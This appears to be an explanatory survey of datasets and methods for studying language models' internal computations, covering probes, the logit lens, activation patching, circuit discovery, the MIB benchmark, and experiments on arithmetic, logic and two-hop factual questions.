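# Datasets of reasoning problems for studying the internal computations of language models

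## What must a set of problems offer to an experiment on a model's internals?

A language model is a neural network that continues text. Given an arithmetic problem, it usually produces an answer, often after some working, but neither the answer nor the working is enough to establish how the network got there. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find out by examining the numbers the network computes along the way. They run a model on a set of problems, record or alter those numbers, and compare the results across problems. They work mostly on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, because a company's chat window gives no access to the model's internal computations.

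The choice of problems limits what an experiment on a model's internals can find. Someone who wants to know whether a model "carries the one" in 27 + 64 needs to compare sums that have a carry with similar sums that don't. A large set of hard contest problems will not help with this.

### Tokens, layers and activations

A model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each model does this in its own way. One version of Meta's Llama, for example, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, *PatchLens*, 2026). Each token becomes a vector, a long list of numbers, which a stack of layers then revises. The vector that a given part of the model computes for a given token is called an activation.

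A layer has two main parts. Attention heads bring in information from other tokens, and a multilayer perceptron then transforms the vector at each token separately. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), expresses the new vector as the sum of the old vector, the heads' output and the perceptron's output. Because this is a sum, researchers can credit a share of the result to a single head. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and picks the next token from those scores. It then appends that token to its input and runs again.

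Attention heads use information only from the current and earlier tokens, so in "27 + 64" the activations at "27" cannot depend on the 64. The sum can only be represented at later tokens.

### Problem, reference solution and trace

*When Thinking Backfires* (2025) reproduces in full an item from GSM8K, a widely used collection of school word problems. Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many clips in May, and the solver must find how many she sells altogether. GSM8K also supplies a reference solution, which divides 48 by 2 to get 24, then adds 48 and 24 to get 72.

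A reasoning trace is the text that a particular model writes between reading the problem and giving its answer. It may follow the same two steps, multiply 48 by 1.5 without ever mentioning 24, or make a mistake and start over.

Datasets supply any of the three, and confusing them leads to bad experiments. The reference solution gives one set of steps that would produce the answer, but doesn't record what a model did. A trace records the output of one model on one occasion. If a researcher searches the activations for "24" because the reference solution contains it, but the model took the 1.5 route, the search fails, and this isn't evidence that the model didn't reason.

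### Tools that read activations

A probe is a small classifier, usually a linear one, that researchers train to predict some property from activations. They label the activations from many problems with the correct value of the property, train the classifier on them, and test it on problems it has not seen. The dataset therefore has to supply labels for intermediate results as well as final answers. A short program can generate these labels for sums. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) probes column-by-column addition with 64 training problems and 64 separate test problems at each of three lengths (two, four and six digits). Tokenization can cause problems with the labels even for addition. If a token already contains the digit that the probe should predict, the probe can simply identify the token, and if a token merges several digits,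 one activation has several labels.

A successful probe shows that information is present in an activation but, as Barez and colleagues stress, not that the model uses it. In *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, Merin (2026) found that a probe can also miss information that is present, which bears directly on how to word the problems. Merin made ten copies of each word problem, differing only in the last digit of one number, and probed the final token of the prompt in four models. An ordinary probe, given one prompt at a time and tested on unfamiliar questions, recovered the digit 12 to 27% of the time, where guessing gives 10%. Once Merin subtracted what the ten copies had in common, a probe recovered it at least 79% of the time on average in every model. With up to 45,000 training questions, the ordinary probe still reached only 52%.

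So when the wording varies from item to item, a probe's failure to find information is weak evidence that the information is absent. On bare additions, where only the numbers change, the ordinary probe recovered both numbers almost perfectly. A probe's success is also ambiguous, because every token Merin varied affected the activations at that final position, even a colour word in an irrelevant sentence. A probe that appears to detect a computed sum may instead be detecting the two numbers being added.

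The logit lens needs no training. It takes an activation from a middle layer and turns it into a list of candidate next tokens, using the conversion that normally follows the last layer. *Interpreting the Latent Structure of Operator Precedence in Language Models* (2025) uses it on prompts such as "2 + 3 * 3 =" to check whether the intermediate product 9 is among the ten highest-scoring tokens before the model answers 11. A number can appear as a numeral or a word, so the study accepts several forms of each value. It also uses a probe in case the product is present but not in the top ten.

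Lincroft and colleagues observe that the method works best when the continuation is a single predictable token. An answer that starts with "The" or "Well" is of little use. Numbers can also be a problem, because some models have one token for "91" and others split it into "9" and "1". If the model splits numbers this way, the lens cannot distinguish 91 from 95 at the position where the answer begins, since both start with "9". The lens also works poorly on some models regardless of the data. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that in BLOOM and OPT 125M, the top candidate in more than half the layers is often the input token.

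Single neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things, so researchers train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few items, called features, from a large learned dictionary. The features come without names. Researchers infer what each one stands for from the texts in which it is active, so they need some texts with the property of interest and some without. Too narrow a choice of texts can mislead them. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar, Saparov and colleagues, 2024) describes cases in which the same neuron seems to stand for different things in different datasets.

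Ideally, the contrasting texts differ in the reasoning they require and little else. *When Thinking Backfires* contains such a pair, although it uses the altered version as a control in a training experiment. That version keeps the story about Natalia selling clips but asks what she sold to her friends, so a reader can copy the answer from the text. A feature that is equally active on both versions probably relates to clips or selling rather than arithmetic.

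### Tools that alter activations

To learn what information a model uses, researchers have to interfere with its computation. In activation patching, they replace an activation with the one the model computes on another prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) describe the procedure in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. For example, researchers run the model on "The Louvre is in" and save its activations. They then run it on "The Colosseum is in", but overwrite one activation with the saved one. If the output moves from Rome towards Paris, that activation carries information about which landmark the prompt names. Researchers repeat this for every layer and position of interest.

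Setting an activation to zero removes everything it holds, including that the text is English and that it concerns a location. Patching in an activation from a second prompt can change one of these things and keep the others the same. The choice of second prompt also determines what the experiment tests. Patching from an Italian version of the Colosseum sentence shows where the model represents the language, while a pair that contrasts "the city of" with "the country of" shows where it selects which fact to recall. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) write in *MIB*, a benchmark for comparing such tools, that the counterfactual input "defines the task to a large extent".

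Their arithmetic data includes this matched pair:

| Prompt | Correct answer |
|---|---|
| The sum of 27 and 64 is: | 91 |
| The sum of 24 and 64 is: | 88 |

The problems 27 + 64 and 24 + 64 differ in one digit and also in the carry, since 7 + 4 produces a carry and 4 + 4 does not. If a patch moves the answer from 91 to 88, the patched activation might hold the digit, the carry or both. Changing 27 to 28 instead gives 92 and keeps the carry, so that pair isolates the digit. No pair can change the carry without changing a digit, which is a good reason to use several kinds of pairs.

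Patching also requires the two prompts to line up token by token, or the experimenter will paste an activation into the wrong place. Outside arithmetic, this requirement tends to keep datasets small. *What's in a Name?* (2026), a study of how models handle drug names, keeps only sets of prompts whose drug names and full texts have identical token lengths and whose two extremes give clearly different outputs, which leaves 168 sets. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) works with 145 pairs of factual prompts. These small collections allow a clean measurement because the altered prompt is itself a sensible sentence with its own right answer. Researchers can compare the logits of the two answers, such as Paris and Rome, instead of looking for any sort of damage to the output.

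Circuit discovery extends the same idea to the whole network. A circuit is a subset of the model's components and connections that researchers propose as the mechanism for a task. The usual methods score each connection on each prompt, average the scores over the dataset, and keep the connections with the highest averages. This takes many prompts. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, use 600 to find each circuit and 200 more to test it. They point out that researchers who average scores this way assume the model handles every prompt in the set by the same mechanism. When they deliberately mixed additions with questions about which object is in which box, the method returned one circuit that did well on both. Even a dataset labeled "addition" may therefore contain prompts that the model handles as different tasks.

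### Two meanings of faithfulness

Researchers judge a circuit by its faithfulness, the share of the model's behaviour that the circuit reproduces when they replace everything outside it. The common formula is

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

Here N is the full model, C is the circuit, and ∅ is the empty circuit, meaning the model with all its components replaced. The replacements usually come from the counterfactual prompt. The measure m is the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of the counterfactual prompt's answer.

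In an example with invented numbers for the pair above, the full model scores 91 above 88 by 4.0, so m is 4.0. With activations from "24 and 64" pasted in everywhere, the model scores 88 above 91 by 1.0, so m is −1.0. With only the circuit left intact, m is 3.0. This gives f = (3.0 + 1.0) / (4.0 + 1.0) = 0.8. The circuit recovers 80% of the distance between the empty circuit and the full model, about the level Rai and colleagues give as the usual target.

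The value of f can fall outside the range from 0 to 1. A circuit with m = 5.0 would score 1.2, because the components outside it were pushing the model away from the correct answer, and one with m = −2.0 would score −0.2. The ratio becomes useless when the denominator is close to zero. If m were only 0.2 for the full model and 0.1 for the empty circuit, a circuit with m = 0.5 would get a faithfulness of 4. To avoid this, a dataset needs problems the model can solve and counterfactuals that change its answer.

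Trace faithfulness is the degree to which a reasoning trace states what determined the answer. It is separate from the faithfulness of a circuit, which can be high on sums that the model answers without a trace. A trace can also be completely faithful when nobody has found a circuit in the model that produced it.

Testing whether a model's answer comes from its written working requires traces with steps that an experimenter can change. In *Making LLMs Say What They Think*, Hong, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) had models multiply two-digit numbers by writing out two partial products and adding them. They altered a partial product slightly and checked whether the sum changed to match. If it didn't, the model was presumably getting its answer some other way, and they trained a probe to recognise such cases. With Qwen3-8B, 23.6% of the test problems had coherent working that the probe classified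 as not producing the answer. Across three models and three tasks, their score for agreement between trace and probe ranged from 44.8 to 75.9%. Some of the shortfall from 100% must be the probe's error, since its accuracy on held-out data was between 83 and 91%.

Other datasets already include the altered reasoning. *RFEval* (2026) pairs each of its 7,186 items with a counterfactual piece of reasoning. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) takes 100 clean traces per task, corrupts a step and deletes everything after it to measure how much that step mattered.

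### The requirements, and why benchmarks miss them

Put together, the needs of these tools come to five requirements.

1. The answer should be checkable, and preferably short. Patching and circuit discovery compare a right token with a wrong one, and the logit lens needs a token to look for. An essay offers neither.
2. The intermediate steps should be known, because probes need labels for them. Where several routes lead to the answer, the labels should match the route the model took, which may mean taking them from its trace.
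3. The wording should be under control, so that two prompts can differ in one respect and still line up token by token.
4. The model under study should be able to do the problems. In tests by Mueller and colleagues, Llama-3.1 8B got 96% of additions right and GPT-2 Small, a much older model, got none. There is no addition mechanism in GPT-2 Small worth looking for with those prompts. Many studies go further and discard every item the model gets wrong, as the operator-precedence study did in settling on 4,401 prompts. The results then describe the model's successes only.
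5. The problems should be absent from the training data. A model that has seen an item may simply recall the answer, and the experiment will then uncover a mechanism for recall. Anwar and colleagues count such contamination among the reasons why test scores overstate what models can do, and researchers have developed ways to check for it.

These requirements conflict. Two-digit sums are easy to check, label and match, but there are only 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers, and a large share of them probably occur somewhere in the training text. The requirement that problems be new to the model must also be looser for factual questions, because the model must have learned each separate fact and only the combination should be new.

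A benchmark that ranks models by accuracy serves a different purpose from an experiment on a model's internals. It has to separate strong models from weak ones, so it includes problems that many models fail. It is also designed for variety, so no two problems share a wording. Because it is public, copies end up in training data. GSM8K has checkable answers and worked solutions, which is more than most benchmarks offer, but its problems have no matched counterparts and each solution shows only one way to reach the answer.

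We can learn little from accuracy alone about how a model solves problems. Merin reports that Ouro-1.4B, a model that passes its input through the same layers up to four times, answers 6.5% of GSM8K problems correctly after one pass and 23% after four. Nearly all of the gain comes with the second pass, which also improves scores on tests with no arithmetic, so the extra passes may not be hidden reasoning steps.

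Converting an existing benchmark works only in part. Mueller and colleagues tried this with the AI2 Reasoning Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions for schoolchildren. The questions had no common template, so the team could not swap one piece of science for another and keep the tokens aligned. Instead, they changed the format by moving the correct option or relabelling the choices. For a question about how a tiger gets its stripes, pairs of original and altered questions can show how the model gets from the option it selects to the letter it prints, but not where it represents anything about tigers.

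## Which short tasks come with matched pairs of prompts?

Most research on circuits relies on a few tasks whose prompts come from templates. Each prompt is a sentence or two long, usually has a one-token answer, and is paired with another prompt that differs from it in a known way.

The best-studied of these tasks is indirect object identification, or IOI. The model reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" and should continue with "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) explains how GPT-2 Small does this with 26 attention heads, grouped into seven classes. Some heads copy the right name to the output, and others suppress the name that appears twice. The paper's tests supported this explanation but also revealed gaps in it.

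The table shows a matched pair for each of five tasks, including IOI. The entity-binding pair is a made-up example, and the others follow the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) of Mueller and colleagues.

| Task | Prompt | Answer | Counterfactual prompt | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to | Mary | The same sentence, but Bob gives the apple | None |
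| Arithmetic | The sum of 27 and 64 is: | 91 | The sum of 42 and 29 is: | 71 |
| Entity binding | The key is in box A and the coin is in box B. Box A holds the | key | The coin is in box A and the key is in box B. Box A holds the | coin |
| Object colour | Salmon meat is pink. What color is salmon meat? (A to D: gray, black, white, pink) | D | The same question (A to D: gray, black, pink, white) | C |
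| ARC science question | How does a tiger get stripes? (A to D: environment, food, offspring, parents) | D | The same question (A to D: food, parents, environment, offspring) | B |

The two entity-binding prompts contain the same words and differ only in which object is paired with which box, so a patch that changes the answer must carry information about the pairing. The colour question includes its own answer, so the model needs no outside knowledge and only has to pick an option and print its letter.

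### How the second prompt changes the question

Each IOI prompt in MIB has eight counterfactuals, which test different things. If the counterfactual has Bob give the apple, Mary and John are both still plausible recipients. Only the clue from the repeated name is gone, so patching from this prompt shows where the model uses that clue. Mueller and colleagues point out that if the counterfactual instead replaces a name with a random one, the task becomes choosing the right name over a name from elsewhere, rather than choosing between Mary and John.

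Other IOI pairs separate which name is repeated from where it first appears in the sentence. "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave an apple to" still repeats John but moves him from second place to first. If Mary gives the apple instead, the repeated name is Mary, who is in second place, as John was originally. Using pairs like these, Mueller and colleagues found that three of GPT-2 Small's heads mainly carry the position and a fourth mainly carries the name.

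If the second prompt in a pair replaces both numbers in a sum with random ones, the circuit found for addition includes every part of the model that depends on either number, even parts that only read the digits. MIB therefore also offers pairs that change one digit or one carry.

A counterfactual can also be harder than the original. Qwen-2.5 0.5B answers every colour question correctly when the options are labelled A to D, but 52% when the labels are random letters such as E, Z, F and L. On the easier ARC questions, the same change lowers its accuracy from 73% to 26%, which is about chance. Activations patched from the random-letter prompts therefore often come from runs in which the model answered incorrectly.

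### What MIB contains

MIB fixes these choices so that researchers can compare methods. Every prompt has predefined counterfactuals, and every task has training prompts for finding a circuit, validation prompts for tuning, and two test sets of equal size. One test set is public, and the other stays on a server, so researchers upload their circuits to get a score. The private set's IOI prompts use names and objects that don't appear in the public data.

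The benchmark covers four open-weight models, the largest being Llama-3.1 8B. The last four columns give the percentage of public test prompts each model answers correctly.

| Task | Training | Validation | Each test set | Llama-3.1 8B | Gemma-2 2B | Qwen-2.5 0.5B | GPT-2 Small |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 10,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 71 | 83 | 99 | 92 |
| Addition | 34,400 | 4,920 | 1,000 | 96 | 65 | 37 | 0 |
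| Subtraction | 17,400 | 2,484 | 1,000 | 88 | 43 | 29 | 10 |
| Object colour | 110 | 50 | 50 | 92 | 100 | 100 | 6 |
| ARC Easy | 2,251 | 570 | 1,188 | 93 | 79 | 73 | 3 |
| ARC Challenge | 1,119 | 299 | 586 | 79 | 59 | 58 | 3 |

Researchers know more about GPT-2 Small than about any other model, and IOI is the only one of these tasks it can do. On the multiple-choice tasks, it does about as well as guessing, even when the scorer considers only the listed options.

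Llama's 71% on IOI has a different cause. Llama always ranks the correct name above the wrong one, so whenever it errs, its answer must be something other than either name. Accuracy also depends on the templates. GPT-2 Small got 79.7% on the IOI prompts in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026).

MIB reports circuit results for arithmetic only on Llama, because Gemma and Qwen split numbers into digits. In all, it scores circuits on 12 combinations of task and model.

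### Two scores for a circuit

A circuit's faithfulness f depends on its size. To compare methods rather than single circuits, Mueller and colleagues have each method rank all the connections in the model, then measure f for circuits made of the top 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5% and so on up to 100%. With k as the share of connections in the circuit C_k, the two scores are

CPR = ∫₀¹ f(C_k) dk

CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(C_k)| dk

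The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the faithfulness curve, and higher is better. It suits finding the parts that help a model do the task. The circuit–model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, where 0 is best. This metric is better for explaining everything the model does, including the effects of parts that work against the right answer.

Suppose a method ranks connections at random, and f stays at 0 until its circuits contain half the model, then rises linearly to 1. The method would have a CPR of 0.25 and a CMD of 0.75, close to what random rankings score in practice. A perfect method would have f = 1 at every circuit size, for a CPR of 1 and a CMD of 0.

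Suppose another method adds the helpful connections first and the harmful ones last. Its circuits have f = 3 up to half the model, and f then falls to 1 as the harmful connections are added. Its CPR is 2.5, far above the perfect method's, and its CMD is 1.5, twice as bad as random.

### Which methods find good circuits?

The direct way to rank connections is to patch each one and see what happens, which takes a run of the model per connection. Edge attribution patching estimates all the effects together from gradients. For a connection from component u to component v,

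effect ≈ (a_u − a′_u) · ∂m/∂a_v

where a_u and a′_u are u's output on the original and counterfactual prompts, a_v is the input to v, and m is the difference between the logits of the two answers. This treats m as a straight line between the two prompts. A refinement called integrated gradients averages the slope at several points along the way.

The refined version did best on average in Mueller and colleagues' tests. Its CMD was 0.00 for Llama on arithmetic and 0.03 for GPT-2 Small on IOI, but 0.22 for Llama on ARC Challenge. Surprisingly, exact patching did not always do best. On IOI, it scored 0.02 with GPT-2 Small but 0.49 with Qwen. Mueller and colleagues had to run it on fewer prompts because it is slow, but they also suspect that the effects of patching single connections may not predict the effect of patching many at once.

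In *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025) identified one way this happens. If two tokens hold the same information and a head attends to both, removing its attention to one shifts the attention to the other, so each looks unimportant alone. They found such cases in every input they checked. Their correction raised the average CPR from 1.56 to 2.13, though CMD stayed about the same.

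In 2025 the organisers of BlackboxNLP, a workshop on interpreting language models, turned MIB into a shared task. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report on three teams that entered eight methods for finding circuits:

- One team averaged the scores of several existing methods. On IOI with GPT-2 Small this gave a CPR of 2.43, against 1.85 for the refined attribution method. The team submitted results only for GPT-2 Small and Qwen.
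- Another discarded connections whose effect changed sign from one sample of prompts to the next. It had some of the lowest CMD scores, but got 0.45 for Llama on the colour questions, where plain attribution patching gets 0.09.
- The last team scored whole paths through the network. Its CMD on IOI was 0.02 for GPT-2 Small and 0.57 for Qwen.

Arad and colleagues conclude that none of these methods was clearly the best. Tests on IOI with GPT-2 Small alone would have made all of them look excellent.

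The leaderboard has stayed open since. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka attribution*, took first place by CPR with an average of 5.6, against 1.95 for the runner-up. Their method learns a ranking by training on circuits of many sizes. An average of 5.6 means that the circuits typically favour the right answer several times more strongly than the full model does, which is odd for an explanation of that model. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) attributes most of the method's CPR advantage over a rival to this overshoot. It reports an average CMD of about 0.92 for the circuits that Arora and colleagues released, against 0.24 for the rival. Random rankings got about 0.7 in the original MIB tests, although those tests ranked connections, whereas *Slaying the Hydra* ranks whole components.

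Arora and colleagues themselves criticise CPR because overshoot at some circuit sizes can hide failure at others, and because half of the area comes from circuits containing more than half of the model. They propose a score that counts how often a circuit prefers the right answer and gives small circuits more weight. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports that a different method, RelP, has the best CMD score on three of five tasks with Llama. Any claim that a method leads MIB therefore needs to include the name of the score.

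### Looking for a single variable

MIB's other track tests claims about what parts of a model represent, whereas a circuit shows only which parts matter. A researcher writes the steps the model might follow as a small program, then tries to find one of the program's variables in the model's activations.

For example, the program computes 17 + 25 with a carry of 1 and outputs 42. If we force the carry to 0, it outputs 32. The researcher then runs the model on 17 + 25 but replaces one part of the activation, the part that supposedly holds the carry, with its value from a run on 30 + 47, which has no carry. The pair passes if the model also outputs 32. The score is the percentage of pairs that pass.

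Methods differ in how they divide up an activation. Some select individual neurons, meaning single numbers in the vector, and others select features from a sparse autoencoder. Distributed alignment search (DAS) uses the program's answers to learn new directions in activation space. The table gives Mueller and colleagues' results for Llama, averaged over layers.

| Variable | Whole activation | Neurons | Sparse autoencoder features | DAS |
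|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry in addition | 35 | 47 | 38 | 54 |
| Position of the right option, colour questions | 46 | 66 | 58 | 77 |
| Continent of a city | 53 | 68 | 64 | 75 |

The city prompts come from RAVEL, a 2024 dataset about the country, continent and language of cities. It tests whether a method can change one fact without changing the others. If we patch Tokyo's continent into a prompt about Paris, the model should put Paris in Asia but still give its language as French. Patching the whole activation tends to change the city's other facts too.

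Averaged over layers, sparse autoencoder features scored between 1 and 14 points lower than neurons in all 16 comparisons in Llama and Gemma. This is a poor result for a tool meant to find better units than neurons. However, the test favours variables that researchers have already named, and it covers only two public collections of autoencoders. It also doesn't measure whether the features help people notice new variables.

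The carry results depended heavily on the choice of counterfactual. Mueller and colleagues first used pairs such as 17 + 75 and 11 + 71, which differ in the carry but have the same tens digits. With these, DAS seemed to find the carry at the last token in Llama's middle layers. But the answers are 92 and 82, so a patch that transfers the tens digit of the answer has the same effect as one that transfers the carry. Random pairs can distinguish the two. For example, when 17 + 25 is patched from 30 + 47, transferring the carry gives 32 and transferring the tens digit gives 72. DAS failed completely on random pairs. Llama may not represent a carry at all, or may represent it in a form that these methods miss.

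In the shared task, one team replaced the linear directions of DAS with non-linear ones. For Llama, this raised the score for a city's country from 58 to 70 and for its language from 63 to 72. It didn't improve the score for the carry. Arad and colleagues are wary of the gains because a flexible enough method can construct a variable that the model doesn't contain, a concern that also applies to probes.

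### Models with a known circuit

Nobody knows the true circuit in an ordinary language model, so researchers use faithfulness as a substitute for correctness. *InterpBench* (2024) avoids this problem with 86 small transformers that researchers trained to contain circuits they had designed. They can therefore check whether a method correctly includes or excludes each connection. In these tests, ACDC, an older method that removes connections one at a time, did better than two methods that learn which parts to remove. There was no statistically significant difference between ACDC and attribution patching with integrated gradients.

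Mueller and colleagues trained a similar model for IOI, with six layers of four heads each. They scored methods by the chance that a true connection ranks above a false one, so guessing gives about 0.5. One form of attribution patching with integrated gradients scored highest, at 0.81. The form that did best on faithfulness in real models scored 0.71. A cruder method scored 0.78, though it did much worse than that form on GPT-2 Small. Exact patching scored 0.28, below the random ranking at 0.44. So high faithfulness is a rather unreliable sign that a method has found the right connections, at least in this one model.

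These transformers are tiny, and each performs a single task. *InterpBench* argues that a method that fails on them will not succeed on a large model. That seems reasonable, but passing is much weaker evidence that a method will work on a large model, because a large model uses the same components for many tasks.

A known circuit is also useful for testing explanations. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) points out that MIB and similar benchmarks check only where a circuit is, while people still do most of the work of explaining what its parts do. It builds on InterpBench to test whether AI agents can do the explaining instead. The IOI circuit would be a poor test because it is so well known that an agent could recite it without finding it. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an answer in which GPT-5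 describes the circuit, including its classes of heads and some of their usual numbers, and cites published work as the source. The answer credits Anthropic, although Wang and most of his co-authors were at Redwood Research.

### Generated logic problems

Unlike IOI, logic problems can have a chain of steps of any chosen length. Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI released ProofWriter in 2020. It contains facts and rules in simple English, with proofs of what follows from them. PrOntoQA, by Abulhair Saparov and He He (2022), uses invented categories such as "wumpus" so that general knowledge doesn't help. A program writes the problems in both datasets, so every step of the proof is available as a label.

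*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a dataset of 20,000 prompt pairs built specifically for patching. The pairs cover 11 rules of propositional logic. In one pair, the first prompt states that A is true and B is false, defines C as "not A or not B", and asks for C, which is true. The second prompt makes B true, so C becomes false. In about half the pairs, the model has to work out one variable before it can work out another.

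For some rules, changing the facts cannot flip the answer. For example, "A or not A" is true whether A is true or false. For 192 pairs, Chen and colleagues therefore had to change the expression instead.

They also wrote each problem in two orders, with the facts before or after the expression. When the expression comes first, its tokens have identical activations in both prompts, so patching them has no effect. A researcher who used only that order might wrongly conclude that the expression plays no part.

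Chen and colleagues studied Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and two sizes of Qwen3. They disabled each model's processing of the facts, the expression and the question in turn, one layer at a time. The facts mattered most in early layers, the expression in middle layers and the question in late layers, in both prompt orders and all four models. Information collected at the last token of each part. In the middle layers, it also moved from the stated truth values to each variable's mentions in the expression. The team compares this movement to the mechanism Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt found for entity binding in 2024. On harder problems, late layers depended more on the original facts (the average correlation with difficulty was 0.45).

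The evidence about individual heads is weaker. Chen and colleagues sorted heads into three groups by role and disabled each group. In Qwen3, this hurt accuracy far more than disabling other heads did. In Llama, disabling each of the three groups had almost the same effect, and in Mistral, disabling heads outside the groups also hurt accuracy badly.

These findings cover only pairs where the model got both prompts right. That is about 75% of pairs for Qwen3 with the facts first, but only 38% for Llama and 35% for Mistral. Coin flips would get both right 25% of the time, so much of the Llama and Mistral data may be lucky guesses. The agreement between the two Qwen3 models is better evidence than the agreement across all four.

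### How far is this from real reasoning?

Tasks such as adding two-digit numbers or remembering who had the apple ask for the answer at once, with no room for written steps, whereas people mainly want to know how models solve long problems. Chen and colleagues leave open whether their stages would hold for longer chains, ordinary English or written reasoning. Mueller and colleagues warn that a field that keeps reusing the same tasks may improve its scores on those tasks and little else, so they included two that researchers had barely studied. A circuit found with one wording of a prompt may also fail to carry over to another wording of the same task.

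The argument for controlled tasks is that only they let us check an explanation. We can predict, for example, that for 17 + 25 a model without the carry should answer 32. If we patch layer 20 while the model works through a page of algebra, we don't know what it should write, so almost any result could fit the explanation.

This is a good reason to use such tasks to test methods, but it only weakly supports conclusions about reasoning in general. The tests so far also give reason for modesty, because even the best available methods still cannot establish whether Llama's computation includes a carry. A carry is about as simple as an intermediate step can be, and Llama gets this task right 96% of the time.

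## Which factual questions reveal a hidden intermediate step?

A carry is hard to recognise in a model's activations because it changes along with the digits. The intermediate step in a two-hop factual question is easier to recognise, since it is usually a person, a place or a date. To complete the prompt "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", a person would first recall that Stevie Wonder sang the song, and then that his mother was called Lula. The song is the head entity, Lula is the answer, and Stevie Wonder, whom the prompt doesn't name, is the bridge entity.

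A researcher who knows the bridge knows what to look for in the activations and at which tokens. Stevie Wonder's name isn't in the prompt, so any sign of it in the activations can't be a copy of the input. Activations at tokens before the song's title don't depend on the title, so signs of the singer can only appear from the title onward.

A model can correctly name the mother of the singer of "Superstition" without first identifying the singer as Stevie Wonder. Some web page may mention his mother, Lula, together with the song, and the model may have learned to link them directly. This matters to people who edit facts inside models, because if a model stores each conclusion separately, correcting its record of who sang a song won't correct its answer about the singer's mother.

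### Does the bridge appear in the activations?

*Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues, 2024) introduces TwoHopFact, a dataset of 45,595 pairs of prompts built from Wikidata, a public database of facts. The researchers chose relations by hand, linked facts that share a bridge, and used templates to turn the linked facts into prompts. Each pair has a two-hop prompt and a one-hop prompt that names the bridge, such as "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". The pairs fall into 52 types, such as "mother of song's singer".

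To test the first hop, they applied the logit lens at the last token of "the singer of 'Superstition'". Their entity recall score for layer l is

recall_l = log softmax(LayerNorm(x_l) W)["Stevie"]

where x_l is the activation after layer l and W is the matrix that produces the model's logits. The result is the log-probability of the first token of the bridge's name. They then changed the song to "Thriller" and checked whether the score for "Stevie" was higher with the original song.

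A model could pass this test just by associating "Superstition" with Stevie Wonder, regardless of the rest of the sentence. A second version of the test therefore keeps the song but changes the relation, for example to "a plagiarist of 'Superstition'".

The test of the second hop asks whether the model uses the bridge once it has recalled it. If it does, it should complete the two-hop prompt much as it completes the one-hop prompt. The consistency score measures how similar the two completions are:

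consistency = −½ H(p₂, p₁) − ½ H(p₁, p₂)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the model's next-token probabilities after the one-hop and two-hop prompts, and H is cross-entropy, which grows as two distributions diverge. Yang and colleagues shifted the activation x_l slightly in the direction that most increases recall of the bridge, and checked whether consistency also rose.

The table gives the percentage of prompts that passed each test at the best layer. Guessing would give 50%.

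| Test | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hop, song changed | 71 | 72 | 78 |
| First hop, relation changed | 63 | 64 | 76 |
| Second hop | 64 | 65 | 61 |

Larger models recalled the bridge more often but were no better at using it. With the 7B model, 46% of prompts passed both the song test and the second-hop test, where chance is 25%. If passing one test were independent of passing the other, about 45% would pass both (0.71 × 0.64), so there is little sign that the two hops tend to succeed on the same prompts.

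The results varied a lot by question type. Questions about the president of the country with a given anthem passed the song-style test 92 to 100% of the time, depending on the model, and the second-hop test 82 to 89% of the time. Yang and colleagues report strong evidence of both hops in up to 23% of question types. They describe strong evidence as covering more than 80% of the prompts in a type, but their cut-off for the two hops together was 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%.

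These are fairly weak tests, because a prompt passes if the score rises at all, even if "Stevie" goes from extremely unlikely to very unlikely. They also don't require the model to give the right answer.

### Does the bridge come too late?

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, compared questions that models get right with questions they get wrong. They built 82,020 two-hop queries from Wikidata, choosing entities with many recorded facts as the bridges. In "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", for example, the bridge is John Lennon and the answer is Yoko Ono.

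Two filters, applied separately for each model, removed queries that the model might answer by a shortcut. A model may associate the head entity with the answer, as "Imagine" with Yoko Ono, so the first filter dropped "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" if the model also completed "The spouse of Imagine is" correctly. A model may also associate the relations with a popular answer, so the second filter dropped the query if the model gave the right answer to "The spouse of the performer is". The filters removed 10 to 14% of the queries, depending on the model.

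The final test sets were much smaller. After sampling to balance the types of bridge, each set had between 172 and 656 queries, depending on the model. One set contained queries where the model answered both the two-hop question and its first hop correctly. The other contained queries where it got each single fact right but failed to combine them.

Biran and colleagues looked for the bridge with Patchscopes, a method that uses the model to generate a description of its own activation. They copied an activation into a new prompt, replacing the one at the final "x" in a list of names with short descriptions, and let the model continue the text. If the continuation was about John Lennon, they counted the bridge as found. Patchscopes can find an entity in early layers where the logit lens doesn't yet rank its name highly.

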